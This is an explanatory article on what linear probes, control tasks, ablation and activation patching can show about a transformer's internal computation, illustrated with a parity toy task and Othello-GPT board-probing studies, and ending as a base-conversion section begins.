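# What linear probes and behavioural experiments can show about a transformer's internal computation

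## Probes, behavioural experiments and toy tasks

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It turns a sequence of symbols into a prediction through a long series of additions and multiplications by numbers called weights, which are learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can follow every step of the arithmetic, but it is much harder to work out what method those steps carry out. A model that adds two numbers correctly might carry digits the way a schoolchild does, look up memorised sums, or use a method nobody has thought of yet.

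Researchers have two fairly easy ways to narrow down what a transformer computes internally. In a behavioural experiment, they change the input and record how the output changes. With a linear probe, which is a small classifier or regression, they try to read some quantity from the numbers inside the model. With either method, people may draw conclusions about the model's procedure that the method can't support by itself. This is easiest to see in a toy task, a small artificial problem with a known rule, because researchers can check the conclusion.

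### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads its input as tokens: words, pieces of words or, in a toy task, single symbols such as digits. Each token becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and from then on the model keeps one running vector at every token position. This running vector is the residual stream. The model consists of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next like this, leaving out a rescaling operation:

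h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. Attn is attention, the only component that moves information between positions. At each position, it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens available to that position, with weights that depend on those tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately and consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible output token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

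An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, an activation in the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, and there is one for every token after each of the 32 layers. These activations presumably contain the intermediate results of the model's computation.

### Behavioural experiments

Suppose a researcher trains a small transformer on strings of 0s and 1s. The correct output is "odd" if the string contains an odd number of 1s and "even" if it doesn't. (Mathematicians call this property parity.)

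In a behavioural experiment on this model, the researcher varies the input and looks only at the outputs. One standard design is the minimal pair, two inputs that differ in a single respect. The strings 0110 and 0111 differ only in their last symbol, which changes the right answer from "even" to "odd". A model that relied only on a correlate of the answer, such as the first symbol or the length of the string, would give the same answer for both.

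Another design is the held-out test, which uses inputs that were absent from training. Its difficulty depends on which inputs the researcher holds out. Holding out a random tenth of the short strings detects a model that has memorised its training examples. Training on strings of up to twenty symbols and testing on strings of thirty is a harder test because it introduces a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test data.

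A model that passes every test computes parity on the tested strings, but the tests don't show how. It might go through the string and flip a switch at every 1, or it might count the 1s and check at the end whether the total is even. Carried out correctly, both procedures give the same answer on every string, so correct answers can't distinguish them. Mistakes might, because a model that counts could fail on strings with more 1s than any in its training data, but a model that makes no mistakes doesn't provide this evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the statistics behind this kind of research, treats the problem as one of underspecification, in which several distinct explanations account equally well for the same inputs and outputs.

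The procedures differ in the intermediate quantities they compute. Flipping a switch produces a running parity after each symbol, while counting produces a running count. This difference is a reason to look inside the model, and it raises three separate questions. Behavioural experiments can show whether the model solves the task, and on which inputs. Probes can show whether a given quantity can be decoded from the model's activations. Showing that the model causally uses that quantity requires an intervention, which changes the quantity inside the model to see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The questions need separate answers because a model can solve parity without computing a count, and a count can be perfectly decodable even when the model's answers don't depend on it.

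### Linear probes

To find out whether the running count is decodable, the researcher runs the trained model on many strings, saves the activation at one layer and position for each, and labels it with the true count. Then the researcher trains a classifier to predict the label from the activation:

prediction = softmax(W h + b)

The vector h is the activation. Training adjusts only the probe's matrix W and vector b, while the model's weights stay frozen. For a continuous quantity, the probe has no softmax and is an ordinary linear regression. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training set, the quantity is decodable at that layer and position.

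*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces the method to work from 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors, one for each word). Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image recognition and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe for the correct category was wrong 99% of the time on the raw input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The fall was almost perfectly steady, although the network was not explicitly trained to produce this pattern.

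One reason to keep the probe linear is convenience, since a linear classifier of this kind has no local minima for training to get stuck in. A better reason is that attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so a later layer could also read in a single step whatever a linear probe can read. The probe's success doesn't show that any later layer does read it.

### Why a high score is weak evidence

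A powerful enough probe, such as a neural network with several hidden layers, could reach 100% accuracy on the parity model even if the activations contained little more than a copy of the input symbols, because the probe could count the 1s itself. The count would then be decodable even though the model had never computed it.

Information theory makes this precise. Let T be the target, X the input and H the activations, which the model computes from X alone. Write I(T; X) for the mutual information between T and X, the amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about T. The data-processing inequality states that

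I(T; H) ≤ I(T; X)

Processing an input can lose information about the target but never add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. The file's raw bytes, printed as a table of hexadecimal digits, contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person would need the picture to recognise the danger in time. In their view, a network's job is to make information usable, and measuring the amount of information doesn't show how usable it is.

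In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to conclude that we would learn only about the language from a perfect probe, not about the model. If no two sentences produce identical activations, which is a mild assumption, one could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its activations. The activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, therefore carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

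A probe's accuracy can't be judged high or low without a comparison. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. One comparison is the floor, which is the accuracy achievable from simple features of the input. Training the probe on random labels and training it on the representations of an untrained network have become standard controls.

**Random labels.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much a probe can learn on its own. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, where the probe must assign one of 45 grammatical tags to each word in a text. For their control task they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these tags beforehand, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They defined

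selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy

and measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically tied on the real task. The large nonlinear probe does nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe does less well on random tags, but 71.2% is still a lot of memorising for a linear model. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on random tags, can also reverse a ranking. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0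 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe on both tasks.

Pimentel and colleagues disagreed with the remedy. They argued that memorising is part of knowing a language, and that in information-theoretic terms there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. They recommended using the strongest probe available and comparing its result with the result from a cruder representation. When they did this for parts of speech in eleven languages, BERT gave more information than fastText, whose word embeddings ignore context, in only five. Even for grammatical relations between words, which depend far more on context, the gain was at most about 12%.

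Pimentel and colleagues' argument holds if the aim is to measure information. But if the aim is to learn what procedure a model runs, it matters whether a quantity is ready for use or still has to be worked out, because a layer can do only so much computing. They partly concede this when they end by urging the field to study "ease of extraction", though they leave others to define it. For finding procedures, then, a linear probe with a control task seems the better instrument, though a rough one.

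Control tasks remain in use on newer models, often in adapted form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes could predict which activations from a written-out chain of reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well using position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still outperformed this control.

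The other control runs the same procedure on an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. Untrained networks do surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the probe error fell from 8% on the raw image to 2% after the random layers. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) mentions earlier work in which untrained recurrent networks outperformed many trained ones on several probing tasks, including predicting which words a sentence contains.

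Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why linear probes can succeed on untrained networks and test the explanation in a simulation where the true coordinates are known. They took points on a square, scrambled the two coordinates through a fixed random nonlinear map and fed the result to a small network. With random weights and a width of only about a hundred units, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, as well as from a trained network, because some weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features will approximate nearly any smooth quantity. The trained and untrained networks did differ when the regression was reversed to predict the activations from the coordinates. At a width of 1,024, the coordinates accounted for about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's activations, 78% in a network trained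 without a penalty on large weights, and 99% in one trained with the penalty. The ordinary probe score was perfect for both trained networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a brain scan found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Similarly, a simple probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews from a BERT with random weights, with better than trivial accuracy. The paper proposes randomised networks as a routine null hypothesis and finds that some probing results disappear and others shrink substantially when compared against them.

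A probe that passes these tests shows that training has made the quantity easy to read, but the quantity may still be a by-product that the model does not use. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who built training sets in which a linguistic property was useless for the task. Probes could still detect the property in the resulting models.

### Why a low score doesn't show absence

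The reverse inference fails too, and two bits are enough to demonstrate it. The exclusive or (XOR) of bits x₁ and x₂ is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, so it is the parity of a two-symbol string. Suppose an activation contains exactly these two bits. A linear probe for XOR needs weights w₁ and w₂ and an offset b such that w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive when XOR is 1 and negative when it is 0:

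- for 00: b < 0
- for 10: w₁ + b > 0
- for 01: w₂ + b > 0
- for 11: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the conditions for 10 and 01 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding those for 00 and 11 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) credits this classic result to Minsky and Papert's work of 1969. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, even though the activation completely determines the answer.

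If a layer computes the product x₁x₂ as well as representing x₁ and x₂, a linear probe can read XOR from it, because XOR equals the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. When a probe fails at one layer and succeeds at the next, the change may therefore reflect a real step in the computation, or it may be a side effect of computing something else. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a network from a toy problem about the AND of pairs of inputs, and XOR is also linearly readable in that network, though with larger weights.

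*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, on six language models. Adding a suitable vector to the residual stream often made a model perform the task. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, this worked even though applying the model's own output matrix to its activations did not reveal the right answer at any layer. A small nonlinear probe, checked against a control task, recovered the answer in five of those ten cases, but every decoder failed in the other five.

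### Ablation and activation patching

To show that a model uses a quantity, researchers must intervene on its internals. In ablation, they delete or mask activations or connections and measure the effect on the output. They may set an activation to zero or replace it with its average over many inputs, with noise, or with a value from another input. They can also target a single decoded variable by removing the directions that probes use to read it. If performance collapses, either the deleted part mattered or the damaged activation was too unlike those in training for later layers to use. If performance holds up, a redundant pathway may have compensated for the deleted part.

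Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention among the technique's other names. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer. Experimenters commonly measure the movement as a logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".

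Barez and colleagues describe a narrower form of patching that replaces only the part of the activation a probe reads. On the parity model, this would be a sharp test of whether the model uses the count to produce its answer. In a run where the count so far is 1, the part that carries the count would be replaced with the same part from a run where the count is 2. If the model relies on the count, it should now give the opposite answer. If it relies on a separate running parity and the count is a by-product, the answer should stay the same. The test is reliable only to the extent that the patch can change the count without disturbing the parity, since a patch that disturbs both would flip the answer in either case.

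If patching a quantity doesn't change the output, the model may still be using that quantity. Copies may exist at other layers or positions, and some effects appear only when several sites are changed together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that, for certain idealised models, patching one site at a time cannot detect some of these interactions.

### What a toy task offers

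The parity model is easy to reason about because the rule is known. The researcher can write down several procedures that would produce the right answers, work out every intermediate value in each, and label any string with the running count, the running parity or any other quantity. New examples are easy to generate. In random strings the count tends to rise with length, so the researcher can generate strings of equal length with different counts and see whether the probe still works. The models are also small enough to train many times from different random starting weights, which shows whether a finding is general to the task or specific to one run.

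None of this reveals the model's procedure. The known rule determines the right answers, but a model can reach them in ways researchers haven't considered. Probing is especially likely to miss these because, as Belinkov notes, researchers must choose the property before training the probe. For instance, a model that tracks the count modulo 4 would give correct answers and might yield respectable scores on probes for count and for parity. A researcher who tried only those two probes would have no reason to look further.

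It is also uncertain how much the results from toy tasks carry over to language models. If a method misleads researchers about a model with one task, a dozen symbols and a known answer, they have good reason to distrust it on a model of ordinary text unless they add further checks. Success on a toy task is weaker evidence that the method will work on a language model, which learns a great many tasks at once and represents them in the same activations. Most of those tasks have no agreed list of intermediate results, and researchers can seldom vary one property of a sentence while holding all the others fixed.

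## Othello: reading a game board from a model trained on move lists

In Othello, researchers can look for a whole board inside the model, rather than the one number per step in the parity model. The rules determine what is on every square after each move, so researchers can label the board exactly. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used such labels to test whether a transformer trained only on lists of moves learns to represent the board.

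They picked Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Discs never leave the board, so a move list directly shows which squares are occupied. A disc's colour is harder to work out, because the disc may have flipped several times.

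Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million weights, and each activation has 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that are occupied at the start. The weights were random at first, and nothing in the input indicates that B4 and C4 are neighbours, or that there is a board at all. Li and colleagues trained two versions to predict the next move, one on about 110,000 championship games and the other on 20 million synthetic games in which both players made random legal moves.

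The synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model on synthetic games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%. The model had never received the move lists used in the test, though some of the board positions may have come up in training through a different order of moves.

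So the model has not simply stored the games. Its legal moves alone don't show whether it tracks the board or relies on a large collection of statistical regularities in move lists.

### Probing for the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Some of the probes were linear and some had a hidden layer. These were the lowest error rates at any layer:

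| Model | Linear probe, error (%) | Nonlinear probe, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Synthetic games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained models than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did much better on the trained models but poorly on the untrained one, so they evidently couldn't reconstruct the board by themselves from traces of the move list in the activations. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The first conclusion has held up well, but the second turned out to depend on how they had labelled the squares.

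### Editing the board

Even at 98.3% accuracy, a probe could be reading a by-product. Li and colleagues therefore edited the board inside the model. They took a partial game, chose one square and changed the activation until the nonlinear probe reported a different disc there, using repeated small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activation at the latest move, p(x) is the probe's prediction, B′ is the board with one square altered, and α is the step size. The loss L is small when the probe assigns a high probability to B′. Unlike in ordinary training, the update changes the activation and leaves the probe's weights fixed.

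A single edit didn't always last. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, presumably because attention brought in information from earlier moves that the edit had not touched. The edits worked best when the experimenters repeated them at five successive layers, from the fourth to the last. Starting earlier interfered with layers where the model's representation of the board was not yet reliable, and starting much later left too few layers to compute new moves.

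If the edit works, the model's N highest-scoring moves should be the N legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues counted as errors any illegal moves in the top N and any legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 ordinary positions, the unedited model averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board, and the edited model averaged 0.12. They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game, and so no training game, could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result would be hard to explain if the model had only learned which moves tend to follow which.

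This is good evidence that the model causally uses the information the probe finds. It doesn't reveal much about how the model encodes that information, because the gradient of a nonlinear probe can point in a different direction for every position.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and the linear probe but changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with mine/yours/empty labels, compared with at most 75.0% with black/white/empty labels.

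The two sets of labels seem almost interchangeable to a person, who knows whose turn it is. They are very different for a linear probe. Let r be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then the colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

c = r × s

So "mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's turns. This is the exclusive-or problem again, so a linear probe can't get the colour from separate directions for r and s. A probe with a hidden layer can compute their product, which would explain why the nonlinear probes did so well.

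The linear probe's score fits this explanation too. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of the squares were empty, and whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would therefore score 53 + 47/2, or about 76.5%. Their linear probes on the synthetic model scored between 76.9% and 79.6%, depending on the layer, so they recovered where the discs were but very little about their colour.

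In hindsight, the relative labels suit the game because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the mover's own, whichever colour each player has. A model that represents "mine" and "yours" can therefore apply the same procedure on every turn. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that attended only to every other move, and so to only one player's moves. They warn of "projecting our preconceptions" when choosing what to probe for. A probe may fail because the researcher described the right quantity in the wrong terms.

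A linear representation also makes for a much simpler edit. Instead of following a gradient, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the residual stream, the probe's own direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. They scored the results in the same way as Li and colleagues:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change whose disc it is | 2.72 | 0.10 |
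| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change whose disc it is, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Undo a flip from the latest move | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The first two edits worked at least as well as the gradient method, which left 0.12 and 0.11 errors on the same tests. Editing a single layer was again not enough. Because each edit is one fixed direction, the result supports a more specific claim than the earlier experiment did, namely that the model uses the directions a linear probe reads.

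The last row comes from a separate probe for the discs that the latest move had flipped. This probe was also accurate, and subtracting its direction removed most of the errors, though far from all. Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find flips represented, because an eight-layer transformer cannot track the board by applying the flips from sixty moves one at a time. They treat the flip directions as a clue to how the model computes the board, but don't claim to know how it does so.

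From about move 30, the legal moves can sometimes be decoded at an earlier layer than the full board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. That is not what we would expect if the model first works out the board and then the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer where the model's own output matrix, applied to that layer, gave exactly the legal moves. The moves also sometimes came first when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that made each move legal.

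They suggest that a simpler procedure might be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. But editing the board still changed the moves after move 30, as the third row of the table shows. The model may run more than one procedure at once, or make a rough guess in the early layers and correct it from the board later. The edits show that the board contributes to the answer, but not that the model computes every legal move from it.

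### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Judging the linear black/white probe took some arithmetic about empty squares. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes judging any probe by placing its score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input already predict the target, and the ceiling is how well the full input can predict it.

Let T be the quantity the probe predicts, O the simple features, and I the full input. Then

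floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, so the floor is the largest share of the variance that any prediction from O could explain. This share is the usual R² of a regression. The gap between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

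U is 0 for a probe at the floor and 1 for a probe at the ceiling. A probe can score below the floor, making U negative, if the activations have lost some of the simple information or contain it in a form the probe can't read. For categories such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor depends on which features one counts as simple, so Garg computed three, each adding features to the one before. The most demanding uses who placed the disc on each square and how long ago, but never simulates a flip. In effect it is the board as it would look if discs kept their original colour. Garg trained new probes on the released Othello-GPT and compared them with all three floors. (The floors in the table are for black/white labels; for mine/theirs labels, Garg's name for mine/yours, they are the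 same or 0.01 higher.)

| Features used for the floor | Floor | U, nonlinear black/white | U, linear black/white | U, linear mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe has an accuracy of 0.74, and against the third floor this gives

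U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

Measured against the first floor, the same probe appears to recover a third of the headroom. But it is less accurate than the third floor, which is set by remembering who placed each disc and ignoring flips. The linear mine/theirs probe has an accuracy of 0.99 and recovers 92% of the headroom even above the third floor, so it must be reading the effects of flips.

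Garg computed that floor with a nonlinear method, which could be unfair to the linear black/white probe, so Garg repeated the comparison using only linear methods. The floor fell to 0.76, still above the probe's 0.745. Garg also gave a linear probe both the placement features and the activations. Adding the activations did not improve accuracy for black/white labels (a change of −0.001) but raised it by 0.18 for mine/theirs labels.

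The linear black/white probe's negative score is consistent with the original claim, because Li and colleagues presented that probe as a failure and based their case on the nonlinear one. The result for the nonlinear probe is less clear. Garg's version has an accuracy of 89% but recovers only 45% of the headroom, so much of its accuracy is available from placement alone. However, Garg trained on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did and calls these values lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best probe, at 98.3% accuracy, would recover about nine-tenths of the headroom above the same floor, though this figure is rough because the two tests sampled different positions.

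So the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board still stands, and its best support now comes from the mine/theirs probes and the edits. An accuracy around 75% or 80% should not be read as partial evidence for a board. The untrained network that Li and colleagues used for comparison, on which a nonlinear probe got about 75%, was an easier standard to beat than the placement floor.

A weakness of the method is that someone has to choose the floor. A floor that approximated flips with a rule of thumb, for example, would be higher than 0.80 and lower every U in the table. Garg recommends stating the choice before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several floors when no single one is obviously right.

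### A lower score without a worse representation

A probe score can also fall because the data have changed. Garg demonstrates this with a second toy task, a meta-analysis, in which a statistician combines several studies of the same effect. Study i reports an estimate xᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ². The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that nobody observes. If μ is the average effect, then

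xᵢ ~ N(μ, σᵢ² + τ²)

and each study should get the weight wᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). Garg trained small transformers to predict μ from the estimates and their sampling variances. To weight the studies correctly, such a model has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter.

The probe's target was log S₁, where S₁ is the sum of the weights. The simple features were the sampling variances, and the full input added the estimates. Because Garg had generated the data from known distributions, the floor and the ceiling could be calculated exactly.

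Garg then introduced a distribution shift. In the training data, sampling variance typically made up 31% of a study's total variance, and in the new data 71%. For the largest model, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. By itself this suggests that the model's representation had broken down on unfamiliar data. But the ceiling had fallen too, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09:

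before the shift: U = (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78

after the shift: U = (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

The probe recovered about the same share of the recoverable information. The data had become less informative, but the representation was no worse. Seeing this requires the ceiling as well as the floor, because the difference between probe and floor halves, from 0.63 to 0.31.

Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. Let Z be the hidden quantity, here τ², and X the evidence about it, here the estimates. If the target hardly depends on Z, the floor rises towards the ceiling:

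headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

where L(O) limits how steeply T can change with Z. If the evidence reveals little about Z, the ceiling falls towards the floor:

headroom ≤ M² I(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

where M limits how far T can vary with Z, and I(X; Z | O) is the mutual information between X and Z once O is known. Both happened in the meta-analysis. When sampling variance is large, τ² matters less to the weights, and it is also harder to infer from the scatter. The second effect was much the larger, since the ceiling fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by only 0.08.

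Even so, the model's squared error rose twelvefold under the shift. Some of that was unavoidable, because the error of an ideal estimator given the true τ² would also have risen, by a factor of roughly six. But the model's error went from 3% above the ideal estimator's to about twice as large. The last layer still contained about as much of the available information about log S₁ as before, so the extra error probably comes from something this probe didn't measure, such as the weighted sum of the estimates or the step that combines the two into an answer.

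### From the board to the legal moves

Later work on Othello-GPT has looked for the individual parts of the model that turn a board into a list of moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, examined the neurons of the MLPs, which are the single numbers between an MLP's two matrix multiplications. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree, which predicts the neuron's value through a series of yes/no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule might be that a neuron is active when one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal has an opponent's disc and the one after that has the mover's own, a pattern that makes a move to the empty square legal.

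A good fit only shows that a neuron's activity correlates with a rule, so Singh and colleagues also ran two kinds of intervention. When they replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees' predictions, the model still chose legal moves with high accuracy. When they removed the neurons instead, performance dropped sharply, with the largest drop in layers 5 and 6.

The other, more specific experiment used two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, such as a diagonal and a row, either of which would make a move there legal. It set the neurons for one pattern to zero and compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 when the targeted pattern was present and by 0.031 when the other was. The contrast was clearer for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, where the probability fell to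 less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the targeted pattern and 0.76% of cases with the other.

So the neurons do some of what their rules describe. But in about two-thirds of the targeted cases on those 48 squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms must contribute. About half the neurons in the layer don't fit a short rule. The trees also leave out the circuits, described in other work, that track ownership as discs flip.

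The evidence on how the model represents the game's rules is weaker because it comes from probes alone. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, took legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one. The illegal move either landed on an occupied square, trapped no discs, or would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activation at that move separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance. A second probe, which also had to identify the type of violation, was right 78% of the time.

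This second probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, even though these are the easiest to detect from the input. The four central squares have no tokens, so a move to an occupied square always repeats a token already in the list. This suggests that information that is obvious in the input is not always easy to read from a later layer.

Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the activation moved from one turn to the next. This worked moderately well. The AUROC was about 0.68, and rose to about 0.75 when they first converted the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few elements from a large learned set. They leave causal claims to future work. Whether the model uses any internal distinction between legal and illegal moves already played remains unknown until someone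 changes these activations and observes the effect on later moves.

The error rate is higher than 0.01% when moves are sampled according to the model's own probabilities. When they had the model generate 1,000 whole games this way, 885 were legal throughout, which implies about one illegal move in 500. The most probable move is almost always legal, but the model gives a little probability to illegal moves, and over nearly sixty turns the chance of sampling one adds up.

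### Other models and other games

Most of this evidence comes from a single network trained on random games, but other architectures can also learn to predict legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. With the full synthetic dataset, fewer than 0.1% of each model's predicted moves were illegal. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3% to 6%.

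Yuan and Søgaard go further, arguing that all seven models learn the layout of the board, and they claim stronger evidence for this than the earlier studies had. They distrust probes, which can pick up spurious correlations, so they compared the models with one another. They took the final-layer activations of two models on the same games, found the linear map that best aligned them, and measured the cosine similarity of the aligned activations, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97% across the pairs they tested.

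This seems to me the weakest evidence for a board in any of these studies.

Two models that receive the same move list could have similar activations because both retain the moves, or just the move number, even if neither represents whose disc is on each square. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, between 27% and 38% of those models' predicted moves were illegal, yet their activations were about as similar as on championship games, where they made far fewer mistakes, so high similarity evidently doesn't require models to predict legal moves reliably. Yuan and Søgaard neither probed for individual squares nor edited any activations, so their study extends the behavioural result to more models but doesn't strengthen the case for a represented board beyond what Nanda and colleagues' edits had shown.

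The training games also matter. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues of an Othello-GPT trained on championship games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that tracked the board should then allow the same next moves. This model accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Li and colleagues had already found that their championship model made more illegal moves than their random-game model and that its board was harder to decode, but a nonlinear probe still got about 90% of its squares right. That accuracy gave little indication of how badly such a model would do once the games stopped resembling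 those of expert players.

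## Base conversion: quantities that can be decoded but are not passed on

When researchers edited the board state that a linear probe could read in Othello-GPT, the model's moves changed too, which supported the probe's findings. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, got a different result for base conversion, a task with an explicit formula. They could decode the formula's intermediates from the activations of transformers trained on the task, but the token where most of these intermediates were easiest to decode passes on something much simpler.

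The task is to find one digit of a number after converting it to another base. The model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right and starting at 0. The correct answer is

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. In base 7, for example, 100 becomes 202, because 100 = 2 × 49 + 0 × 7 + 2. For the middle digit (D = 1), the formula suggests four steps:

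1. Raise the base to the power D: 7¹ = 7.
2. Divide N by the result: 100 / 7 ≈ 14.29.
3. Round down: 14.
4. Take the remainder after dividing by 7: 0.

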